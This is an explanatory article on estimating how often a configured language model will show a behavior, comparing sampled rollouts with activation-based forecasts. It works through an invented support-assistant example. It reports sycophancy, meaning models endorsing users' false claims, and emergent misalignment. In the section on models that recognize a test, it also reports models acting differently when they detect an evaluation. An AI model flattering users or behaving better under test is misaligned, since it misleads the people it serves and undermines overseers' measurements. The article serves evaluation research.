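# Forecasting a Configured Language Model's Behavior from Its Internal States Instead of Sampling Its Outputs

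## What it means to forecast a configured model's behavior

Behavior forecasting means estimating, before a language model goes into use, how often it will do something, such as refuse a request or agree with a false statement. It is needed whenever someone changes a model's setup. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more likely to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A good forecast would have quantified the change before release.

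An evaluator can get such a number by running the model many times and counting how often the behavior appears. The evaluator can also predict that count from the values the model computes while it processes a prompt, usually before it has written anything.

### From a prompt to many possible answers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to the possible next words, given the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To produce text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute fresh probabilities for the token after that. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

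P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Decoding settings control how the next token is drawn. The most important is temperature. If the model gives token w a score s(w), the probability of w at temperature T is exp(s(w)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, as defined in a University of Washington lecture. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Under any other common setting, the same prompt can lead to many different answers.

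*Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes two phases in how a model answers a prompt. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, using the stored results for all earlier tokens at each step.

The model processes text in a stack of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. Each activation has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3.5-9B, the main model studied in *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026). A probe is a small predictor, often linear, that researchers train to read some property from activations. A prompt-time readout is a prediction that uses only activations available after the model has processed the prompt and before the first answer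 token.

### Configurations, and one example

A model's configuration is everything set before the user's first message. It includes the weights, with any fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), the decoding settings, and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. It also includes any steering vector, a direction that software adds to the model's activations during generation to strengthen or weaken a behavior.

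Small differences in configuration can change a model's behavior a lot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and tested it on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for an incorrect or alternative answer. The model was right 81.9% of the time with a prompt that put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special prompt, and 8.7% with a prompt that put agreement first. The last result is in line with the prompt, but side effects are harder to foresee. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, warn that an innocuous instruction to "be supportive" may produce a chatbot that never challenges harmful ideas. Steering has the same problem on a larger scale. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored three models on 67 behaviors and found that steering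 one behavior significantly shifted roughly 22 to 33 others.

Suppose a shop selling kitchen appliances sets up a support assistant. Its system prompt contains the shop's policies, including a 30-day limit on returns, and an instruction to keep customers happy. A customer writes that she bought a blender seven weeks ago and knows the shop accepts returns for 60 days. The behavior of interest is the assistant endorsing a customer's false claim. The assistant is invented, and all numbers about it are illustrative.

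The shop would have trouble spotting this behavior from satisfaction surveys. In Naveed and Fain's user studies, participants rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the ordinary model and the two versions told to be agreeable did not differ significantly.

A rollout is one answer that the assistant generates by random sampling under its settings, or a whole conversation. A judge, which can be a fixed rule, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the rollout shows the behavior. The choice of judge therefore defines the behavior. For example, the rubric in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) does not count a polite opening such as "I understand why you might think that" as sycophancy if the model goes on to correct the user. It usually does count an answer that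 begins "You are right" and then explains why the user is wrong, because the explicit agreement misleads. Under that rubric, a rollout in which the assistant tells the blender customer that she is right about the 60 days and then quotes the 30-day rule would probably count too, though someone could reasonably design the judge not to count it.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reserves "sycophancy in the strict sense" for agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false, and its dataset keeps only facts that a model judges correctly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies a similar filter. These filters separate deference from ignorance, which can also lead a model to endorse a false claim. The distinction matters less for the shop, because the customer gets wrong information either way and the return policy is in the system prompt.

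### The rate for one prompt and the rate for a configuration

Write c for the configuration, x for the prompt and y for a rollout, and let the judge J(x, y) equal 1 if the rollout shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The prompt-level rate is the expected value of the judge's verdict over all the rollouts that this one prompt could produce:

p(c, x) = E[ J(x, y) | c, x ]

Because J is always 0 or 1, this expectation is the probability that a rollout shows the behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). If the blender message has a prompt-level rate of 0.30, about three in ten answers to that exact message will endorse the 60-day claim.

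Rates strictly between 0 and 1 are common. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt in six behavioral test sets from each of four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Between 23% and 88% of prompts gave mixed outcomes, depending on the model and the test set. The true share must be somewhat higher, because ten samples will often miss a behavior that occurs only a few percent of the time.

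The configuration-level rate averages the prompt-level rate over the prompts that the configured model will receive:

r(c) = E[ p(c, x) | c ]

The expectation here is over x, with each kind of prompt weighted by how often it arrives. For the shop's assistant, the calculation might look like this, assuming every message within a row has the same rate.

| Customer's message | Share of messages | Prompt-level rate | Contribution to the average |
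|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no false claim | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a false claim tentatively | 6% | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| States a false claim plainly | 3% | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| Insists angrily on a false claim | 1% | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| All messages | 100% | | 0.018 |

The configuration-level rate is 1.8%, but the rate among messages that contain a false claim is 18%. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which population of prompts it covers. If angry customers became twice as common after a product recall, the configuration-level rate would rise even if the assistant stayed the same.

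A deployer needs to know the configuration-level rate over its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate this rate, which they call prevalence, for OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next answer, and applied judges that they had frozen in advance. They object that ordinary safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so the failure rate on those prompts may differ from the rate in use. They also point out that a reported rate is always a rate of verdicts by an imperfect judge. That caveat also applies to a forecast from activations, which can at best reproduce the judge's verdicts.

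Most activation studies predict something narrower. Kortukov and colleagues train probes on the probability of a behavior given one text, which is the prompt-level rate or its equivalent partway through an answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, train theirs on a single greedy answer per prompt, so the target is one outcome rather than a rate. *Neural Transparency* comes closer to describing a configuration, since Karny and colleagues take their reading at the last token of the system prompt. However, they obtain a score for how strongly a trait is present, which is not yet an estimate of what share of answers will show the behavior.

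Averaging prompt-level forecasts over a representative sample of prompts can still give the configuration-level rate. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, note that auditors can combine per-input forecasts this way to describe a system as a whole, and that individual forecasts can be used to decide which risky queries to send to a human. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but if the predictor's forecasts are too low for every angry message, the average will also be too low.

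More seriously, these probe studies mostly vary the prompt and leave the configuration alone, but the shop wants to compare "keep customers happy" with some other wording on the same customers. A predictor that ranks prompts well under one system prompt may fail under one absent from its training data, so tests on held-out configurations are important.

### Why the prompt's activations could carry a forecast

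The case for a prompt-time readout rests on how generation works. After prefill, the model computes every answer from the stored results for the prompt. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes each new token as depending on the previous token and on a cache that starts as the prompt's and grows by one entry per step. Given the weights and decoding settings, the state at the end of the prompt therefore fixes the probability of every possible answer. Adding a judge fixes the prompt-level rate too, so the rate is determined before the first token is generated, even though nobody has computed it.

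This argument doesn't show that the rate is easy to read from activations. The text of the prompt also fixes the rate, given the same weights and settings, but that doesn't make the rate easy to see in the text. Forecasting depends on whether a small predictor can extract the rate from activations. A readout also usually takes only part of the stored state, often one layer at one token, and the relevant information may lie elsewhere.

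There is decent evidence that some information about a model's coming answer can be read from its internal states. Dong and colleagues trained small neural networks on the activations at the end of the prompt and predicted, better than chance, the answer's length, the animal a story would feature, and whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct. Asking the models directly worked much worse. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, models without instruction training gave estimates almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and most of the instruction-trained models did only slightly better.

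It is less clear whether the model uses this information. Rhyme is a convenient test because the rhyming word comes at the end of a line, and a model might prepare for it earlier. *What's the plan?* added a vector to the activations at the end of the preceding line, which changed the later rhyme and the words leading up to it in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the future rhyme from activations in three model families, but when they swapped activations to test for causation, only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. A forecaster doesn't need a causal link as long as the correlation holds, but without one, the correlation may break under a new system prompt.

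### Why they cannot settle a single outcome

Even a perfect readout of the blender message would give the shop only the probability, 0.30, and not which reply this customer will get, because the random draws come afterwards. Kortukov and colleagues give an example from a test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. Two answers to the same prompt began differently. After "Okay, so I need to" the model went on to comply 70% of the time, and after "Alright, so I need to" only 40%. If those were the only two openings and equally likely, the prompt-level rate would be 55%, and no reading taken at the prompt could show which opening the model would draw. Anyone who has to predict individual outcomes at a rate of 0.30 will do best by always predicting "no", and will be wrong 30% of the time.

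The customer's later messages also come afterwards. She may accept the first answer, or she may send a photograph of a sign that she believes says 60 days. The rate for a whole conversation is therefore an average over what customers write as well as what the model writes, and the activations from her first message contain at most indirect clues about her second.

### What a forecast has to get right

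A forecast should be accurate, which means it should be close to the true rate and should put two configurations in the right order when a deployer has to choose between them. Calibration is a separate property. Among prompts that receive a forecast of 0.30, about 30% of rollouts should show the behavior. A predictor can rank prompts perfectly and still give probabilities that are all double the true rates.

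Rare behaviors are hard to forecast with either method. An evaluator who draws a few hundred rollouts will probably miss a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 answers, and there will be few positive examples for training a probe. Jones and colleagues stress that such behaviors still occur in a deployment with billions of queries.

The main attraction of using activations is that they can take less compute than sampling. Sampling multiplies the compute needed for an answer by the number of rollouts, and Levy and colleagues regard that as impractical for deployed reasoning models, where one run can take thousands of tokens. A prompt-time readout needs only the prefill. But a probe that predicts rates has to learn from sampled and judged rollouts, so it saves compute only if it is used repeatedly. The probe also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model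 generally do not have.

A model's behavior can also drift over a long conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their method starts from real conversations that may already be many turns long. A reading taken at the shop assistant's first prompt has no such history. He and Jiralerspong leave forecasts for longer interactions to future work.

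## Estimating a behavior's rate by sampling

Sampling has two advantages over a forecast from activations: it measures the behavior itself, and textbook formulas give the size of its random error. Probes are trained on sampled rates, so errors in those rates carry over to the forecast.

### The procedure

Suppose the kitchen shop wants to know how often its assistant endorses a customer's false claim, among messages that contain one.

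1. Fix the configuration, record it, and keep it as customers will meet it. It is tempting to lower the temperature to get steadier answers, but that changes the rate itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a true/false test on which a model averages 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0.
2. Draw prompts at random from the expected use, for example from last month's customer messages.
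3. Generate one or more rollouts per prompt, each with fresh random draws. For whole conversations, a simulated customer usually has to write the later messages.
4. Judge every rollout by a rule chosen before anyone sees the results.
5. Report the rate with an interval, along with the number of prompts, the rollouts per prompt, and the judge's version and threshold.

For a single prompt, the share of rollouts that show the behavior is an unbiased estimate of the prompt-level rate, as Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) note in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. The estimate's errors average to zero over many repetitions, but a single estimate from ten rollouts is typically off by about 14 percentage points when the true rate is 0.30.

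### How many samples

Take the simplest design first, with n independent prompts and one rollout for each. If r is the configuration-level rate, the standard error of the estimate is √(r(1 − r)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. To get a margin of d, the evaluator needs

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

Estimating a rate of 10% with a margin of 2 points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864 samples. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many.

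A fixed margin is not much use for a rare behavior, because the shop learns almost nothing from an estimate of 0.1% plus or minus 2 points. The relative standard error, √((1 − r)/(nr)), is a better target. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a relative error of 20% requires 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.04), or about 25,000 samples, which would contain about 25 hits. For rare behaviors, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of hits.

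With no hits, the standard formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong. The evaluator can instead calculate a 95% upper bound by finding the true rate r at which n samples would have only a 5% chance of producing no hits. That chance is (1 − r)ⁿ. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, setting the chance to 5% gives a bound near 3/n, known as the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates a 95% upper bound of 0.57% for zero hits in 520 prompts. With 100,000 samples, the bound is 0.003%.

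Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 1 in 100 would get through a 520-prompt test without showing the behavior only 0.5% of the time, while a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would do so 59% of the time. Passing the test is therefore good evidence against the higher rate but weak evidence against the lower one. Testing for lower rates requires either more samples or some way of extrapolating beyond them.

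### New prompts or more rollouts per prompt

Now suppose the evaluator draws m prompts and generates K rollouts for each. The estimate is the average of the m prompt-level shares, and it has two sources of random error. For a prompt with rate p, the share from K rollouts has variance p(1 − p)/K. The rates themselves also differ between prompts, with variance Var(p), so a different draw of prompts would have given a different average. The law of total variance adds the two parts, and averaging over m independent prompts divides the sum by m:

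Var(r̂) = [ Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K ] / m

More prompts shrink both parts. More rollouts per prompt shrink only the second.

For example, 60% of the shop's false-claim messages in the earlier table had a rate of 0.05, 30% had a rate of 0.30, and 10% had a rate of 0.60. The average rate is 0.18, Var(p) is 0.0321, and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.1155.

| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
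|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.2 | ±2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 | ±4.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.8 | ±11.3 |
| 100 | unlimited | 1.8 | ±3.5 |

The first three rows all use 1,000 rollouts. For a fixed total of N = mK rollouts, the variance is [K × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]]/N, which rises with K whenever p differs between messages. In the last row, even an unlimited number of answers to each of 100 messages gives a worse estimate than one answer to each of 1,000 messages.

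Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce or hard to obtain. If obtaining a prompt takes c times the resources of generating a rollout, the best K is √(c × E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)). With the shop's numbers and c = 10, that is six rollouts per prompt. Repeats also help more when answers to the same prompt vary a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, variation between answers to one question tended to exceed variation between questions. That finding comes from tests of correctness and may not apply to behaviors such as sycophancy. Training a probe on prompt-level rates requires repeats in any case, because a single rollout gives only a 0 or a 1.

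Treating 1,000 rollouts from 100 prompts as 1,000 independent samples understates the standard error. In the shop's case, it would give 1.2 points instead of 2.1, because the rollouts are worth only about 340 independent ones. Miller's remedy is to compute one average per prompt and base the standard error on the spread of those averages. Paraphrases of one question also belong in the same group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this grouping strictly, and in one of its analyses 670 judged answers count as 52 independent units. If there are no hits, 3/m is a safe upper bound on the rate, while 3/(mK) is generally too low.

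Published results don't always include the data needed for the correct calculation. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. This gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful answer. Users receive single answers, though, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer because the card doesn't include the number of harmful answers.

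To compare two system prompts, the shop should run both on the same customer messages. Messages that are hard under one prompt will usually be hard under the other, so much of the variation between messages cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. If the results aren't paired by problem, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

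### Errors in the judge

All these formulas describe random error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes variation between items, prompt wordings and repeated answers, which averages out, from the effects of the scoring method, model and temperature, which do not. An evaluator can detect those effects only by repeating the measurement with a different scoring method, model or temperature.

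An imperfect judge shifts the reported rate in a predictable way. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of other answers it flags. The expected reported rate q, and the correction that recovers the true rate r, are

q = s × r + f × (1 − r)  and  r = (q − f) / (s − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge's errors push low rates up and high rates down. If a judge wrongly flags 30% of negatives and misses 10% of positives, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. Most unwanted behaviors occur much less often than that, so false positives are the main worry.

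Suppose the shop's assistant invents a discount code in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and the judge catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 answers, 100 contain invented codes, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900 answers. The reported rate is therefore 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false. Sampling another million answers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Even a much more accurate judge could produce many false flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that when the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half the flags are false.

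With s and f known exactly, the correction gives (0.0109 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), which is 0.1% again. In practice the shop has to estimate them from answers that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance. With n judged answers, n₀ labeled negatives and n₁ labeled positives, it is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)²

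More rollouts shrink only the first term. If the shop estimates f from 500 labeled negatives, the second term leaves a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points on a rate of 0.1%. Reducing that to 0.02 points would take over 300,000 labels. Having people check the 1,089 flagged answers would be much less work, and it would remove the false positives and leave only the missed cases to estimate.

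The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled answers and the new ones. A system prompt that makes the assistant more polite could break this assumption if the judge misclassifies politeness as agreement. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, sensibly presents the unadjusted estimate as the main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis.

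A judge can also miss nearly all instances of a behavior. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Only crashes and failed hard checks triggered the gate, even though the language model behind the scoring often described the defects in its notes. Because the flag rate and the measured sensitivity are both zero, the correction becomes zero divided by zero. The study covers one small company's system, but a reported rate of zero is always a reason to check that the judge can detect the behavior at all.

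### How much the judge, threshold and questions matter

Several recent measurements come from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces harmful behavior on unrelated prompts. Evaluators usually have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and count low scores as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same answers with different judges and scoring rules. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised one model's misalignment rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. For another model, the rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. When they averaged the possible scores for each answer, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigned to them, the rate was 32.71% under either rule.

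Comparisons between rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the threshold between 20 and 40 for about half a million scored answers, and the direction of change after training stayed the same in over 96% of runs. The test did not vary the judge, but it suggests that the shop can trust a ranking of two system prompts under one fixed judge more than either prompt's rate by itself.

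The choice of questions can hide a behavior completely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared a popular set of eight questions with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but the larger set showed a clear increase in discriminatory answers. More rollouts on the eight questions would not have revealed this increase. Across 104 fine-tuned models, the two measures correlated at 0.84, so the short set measures overall severity fairly well, but it gives little information about which behaviors changed.

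### Prompts and settings unlike real use

An interval applies only to the population from which the evaluator drew the prompts. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The difference is partly deliberate, since such tests imitate attackers. But even if the behavior never appears in these tests, the evaluator cannot bound its rate in ordinary use without assuming some link between the two populations.

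Forecasts are much more accurate when they are based on real conversations. Across 60 pairs of behavior and model, the forecasts Williams and colleagues made this way correlated at 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates observed after release. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, many rates barely changed, and the forecasts did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, at least on the overall score the researchers had chosen in advance.

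The largest forecasting error was for a behavior in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the observed rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from the prompts. Without those differences, the largest error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold. An evaluator therefore has to reproduce the tools and software around the model as well as the messages.

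People without access to private logs can estimate a behavior's rate from public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimated rates were typically within about a factor of three of the production rates. For behaviors tied to tool use and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat, the errors were about 37 times larger than for other behaviors.

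### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI states that such awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Suppose the shop's assistant endorsed false claims 2% of the time when it recognized a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognized 99% of test prompts and mistook 5% of real messages for tests, the shop would measure a rate of 2.1%, although the rate for real messages would be 9.6%.

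Those recognition rates are realistic, at least for a model that is asked directly. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and almost the same share, 5.1%, when the answers were regenerated. These rates measure whether the model can spot a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted. In its own reasoning, the model explicitly mentioned being tested for alignment in 27% of transcripts from scheming evaluations and 0.018% of real conversations.

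## Reading a trait score from the configuration's activations

The kitchen shop can compare two system prompts without generating answers from either. It needs a trait direction, which is a direction in activation space that separates answers with a behavior from answers without it. It then measures how far each prompt moves the model's activations along that direction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Persona Vectors* for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination, and several later studies follow it.

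### From contrasting prompts to a score

Karny and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and their version shows the steps.

1. Write pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. They had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs per trait. For empathy, one prompt asks for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. Generate answers to questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. With 40 questions and ten system prompts, each trait needed 400 answers.
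3. Have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and drop the answers that did not follow their prompt. They kept answers above 50 from the prompts asking for the trait and below 50 from the prompts asking for the opposite.
4. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's.
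5. Run a new configuration's prompt through the model, take the activation of its last token, and project it onto the direction.

If μ₊ is the average activation with the trait, μ₋ the average without it, and a the last-token activation of the new configuration, the direction v and the score s are

v = μ₊ − μ₋  and  s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product a · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A new system prompt requires repeating only the last step, which takes one prefill.

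Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) over the sycophantic answers and (0.5, 1.0, −1.5) over the honest ones. The direction is the difference, (1.5, 0, 2.0), and its length is 2.5.

| System prompt | Last-token activation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep customers happy | (1.5, 3.0, 0.5) | (2.25 + 0 + 1.0) / 2.5 | 1.3 |
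| Be polite, but correct mistakes | (0.5, 2.0, −0.5) | (0.75 + 0 − 1.0) / 2.5 | −0.1 |

The shop would expect more sycophancy from the "keep customers happy" prompt. The middle entry also differs between the two prompts, but it doesn't affect the score because the two groups of answers did not differ in that entry.

Karny and colleagues read a negative score as a sign of the opposite trait. This is risky because zero is not a natural dividing line. In the example, the sycophantic average scores 1.6 and the honest average scores −0.9, so the midpoint is 0.35. A prompt scoring 0.1 would be closer to the honest average despite its positive sign. Even the midpoint may be misleading, since the two averages come from answer tokens and the reading comes from a prompt token. It is safer to compare the score with that of the same model under its usual system prompt.

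The score also depends on where in the text the activations are read. Karny and colleagues read them at the end of the system prompt, before any user message. A token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so the calm customer and the angry one get the same score. The shop could instead read the activations after each of a few hundred real messages and average the scores. This would need a prefill per message, but the average would reflect the customers the assistant will meet.

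### Wording, length and layer

A direction depends strongly on the prompts that produced it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. The experiment paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of describing ordinary use, and used the same task text with all 36 pairs. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

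Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the awareness score rose with model size under one wording (a correlation of 0.94), fell under another (−0.82), and showed no trend under a third. Noël estimates that, with a single wording, such scores rank models with a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited extra test items would raise the reliability only to 0.021, but unlimited extra wordings would raise it to 0.54.

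Those figures are for comparisons between models. The shop is comparing prompts on one model, so its results are probably more reliable. It should still build the direction from many differently worded pairs, and check whether the two system prompts rank in the same order when it scores them with each pair's direction separately. If the order changes from pair to pair, the comparison reflects the pairs' wording more than the assistant.

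The new prompt's form can also change the score. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter system prompts got scores of larger magnitude than longer ones with the same meaning, and that stable readings required complete, properly punctuated sentences. Comparing the scores of a one-line prompt and three pages of policy would therefore partly measure the difference in length.

Evaluators usually try every layer and keep the one that works best on some test. This is reasonable as long as they report accuracy on configurations they didn't use to choose the layer.

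### Whether the score matches what the model does

Karny and colleagues tested their scores against requested trait levels, not against behavior. They asked Haiku to write system prompts expressing each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level, and regressed the scores on the requested levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. They had used the same regressions to choose the layer, which inflates these figures somewhat.

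The larger problem is that a requested level describes the prompt, and a model does not always do what its prompt requests. A person could probably also recover the levels by reading the 25 prompts. Nobody generated answers under those prompts and had a judge score them, so the regressions cannot show whether a prompt with a high sycophancy score leads to sycophantic answers.

The user study does not check the scores against the chatbots' behavior either. Eighty participants each designed a chatbot for emotional support and guessed how strongly it would show each trait. Their guesses correlated with the scores on every trait expression that could be analyzed, but differed significantly in level on 11 of 15. Participants expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge their chatbots, but this follows only if the scores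 are right, which the study assumed. The study stored participants' ten-minute conversations, which a judge could have rated, but it again used the scores to measure the finished chatbots' personalities.

Participants who saw the scores reported more trust in their chatbot afterwards, 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, but did not feel better able to predict unintended behavior. It would be unfortunate if a score that nobody had checked against behavior mainly increased trust.

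*Persona Vectors* is usually cited for the stronger claim that the last prompt token's activation can predict how much of a trait a prompt will induce. How strong any such correlation is depends heavily on which configurations are included. A set that runs from "flatter everyone" to "never flatter anyone" will give a high correlation even if the projection only separates the extremes. The shop is choosing between two sensible prompts that both ask for politeness, so it needs the correlation to hold among prompts like those.

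Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give an example in which a projection does not reliably predict behavior. They started from the behavioral economics finding that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they built a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates settled outcomes from open ones, including in new prompts. They then asked the model to wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Across all prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84 francs larger. After they controlled for factors such as the prompt's subject and the size of the amount, the difference shrank to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection correlated at 0.072 with the difference in wagers and at 0.001 with the difference in stated appetite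 for risk.

The study's direction describes a feature of the prompt rather than a behavior, so one built from judged answers might do better. The study also tested only one small model. Still, a correlation that looked convincing over a mixed set of prompts disappeared among comparable ones, so anyone offering a trait score as a forecast should check that it holds among comparable prompts.

A direction built from judged answers reflects the judge's weaknesses. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play games such as dividing $100 with another player. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the judged altruism and the projection onto that direction. However, they computed the projection from the tokens of the finished answer, so it measured existing text and did not forecast the model's behavior.

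Adding the directions to the model's activations affected its words and its choices differently. In a game about making amends for a loss, strong steering toward altruism tripled the judge's ratings but increased the money offered by only 50%. In several games, steering toward forgiveness made the model's words more forgiving but its choices less so, because it began to talk about rebuilding trust cautiously while sending smaller amounts. For the shop, the equivalent would be a direction that tracks warm, apologetic phrasing but not whether the assistant endorses the 60-day claim.

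Sun and Zhang also found that prompts encouraging selfishness produced about the same ratings and projections as no prompt. The model may already be selfish by default, or the opposite end of the altruism direction may not represent selfishness. In the second case, a low score would be weak evidence of the opposite trait.

### How deeply an instruction changes activations

A cruder reading measures how much a system prompt changes the activations overall, without regard to the trait. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured this in 17 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, using 20 system prompts and 100 user queries. At each layer, they used centered kernel alignment to compare the activations for the same query with and without the system prompt. This measure equals 1 when the tokens keep the same pattern of similarities to one another, even if the activations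 as a whole have been rotated or rescaled. They counted a layer as changed if the measure fell below 0.95.

| Type of system prompt | Average share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Restriction to a subject | 26.2% |
| Safety instructions | 7.3% |
| Minimal instructions | 4.9% |

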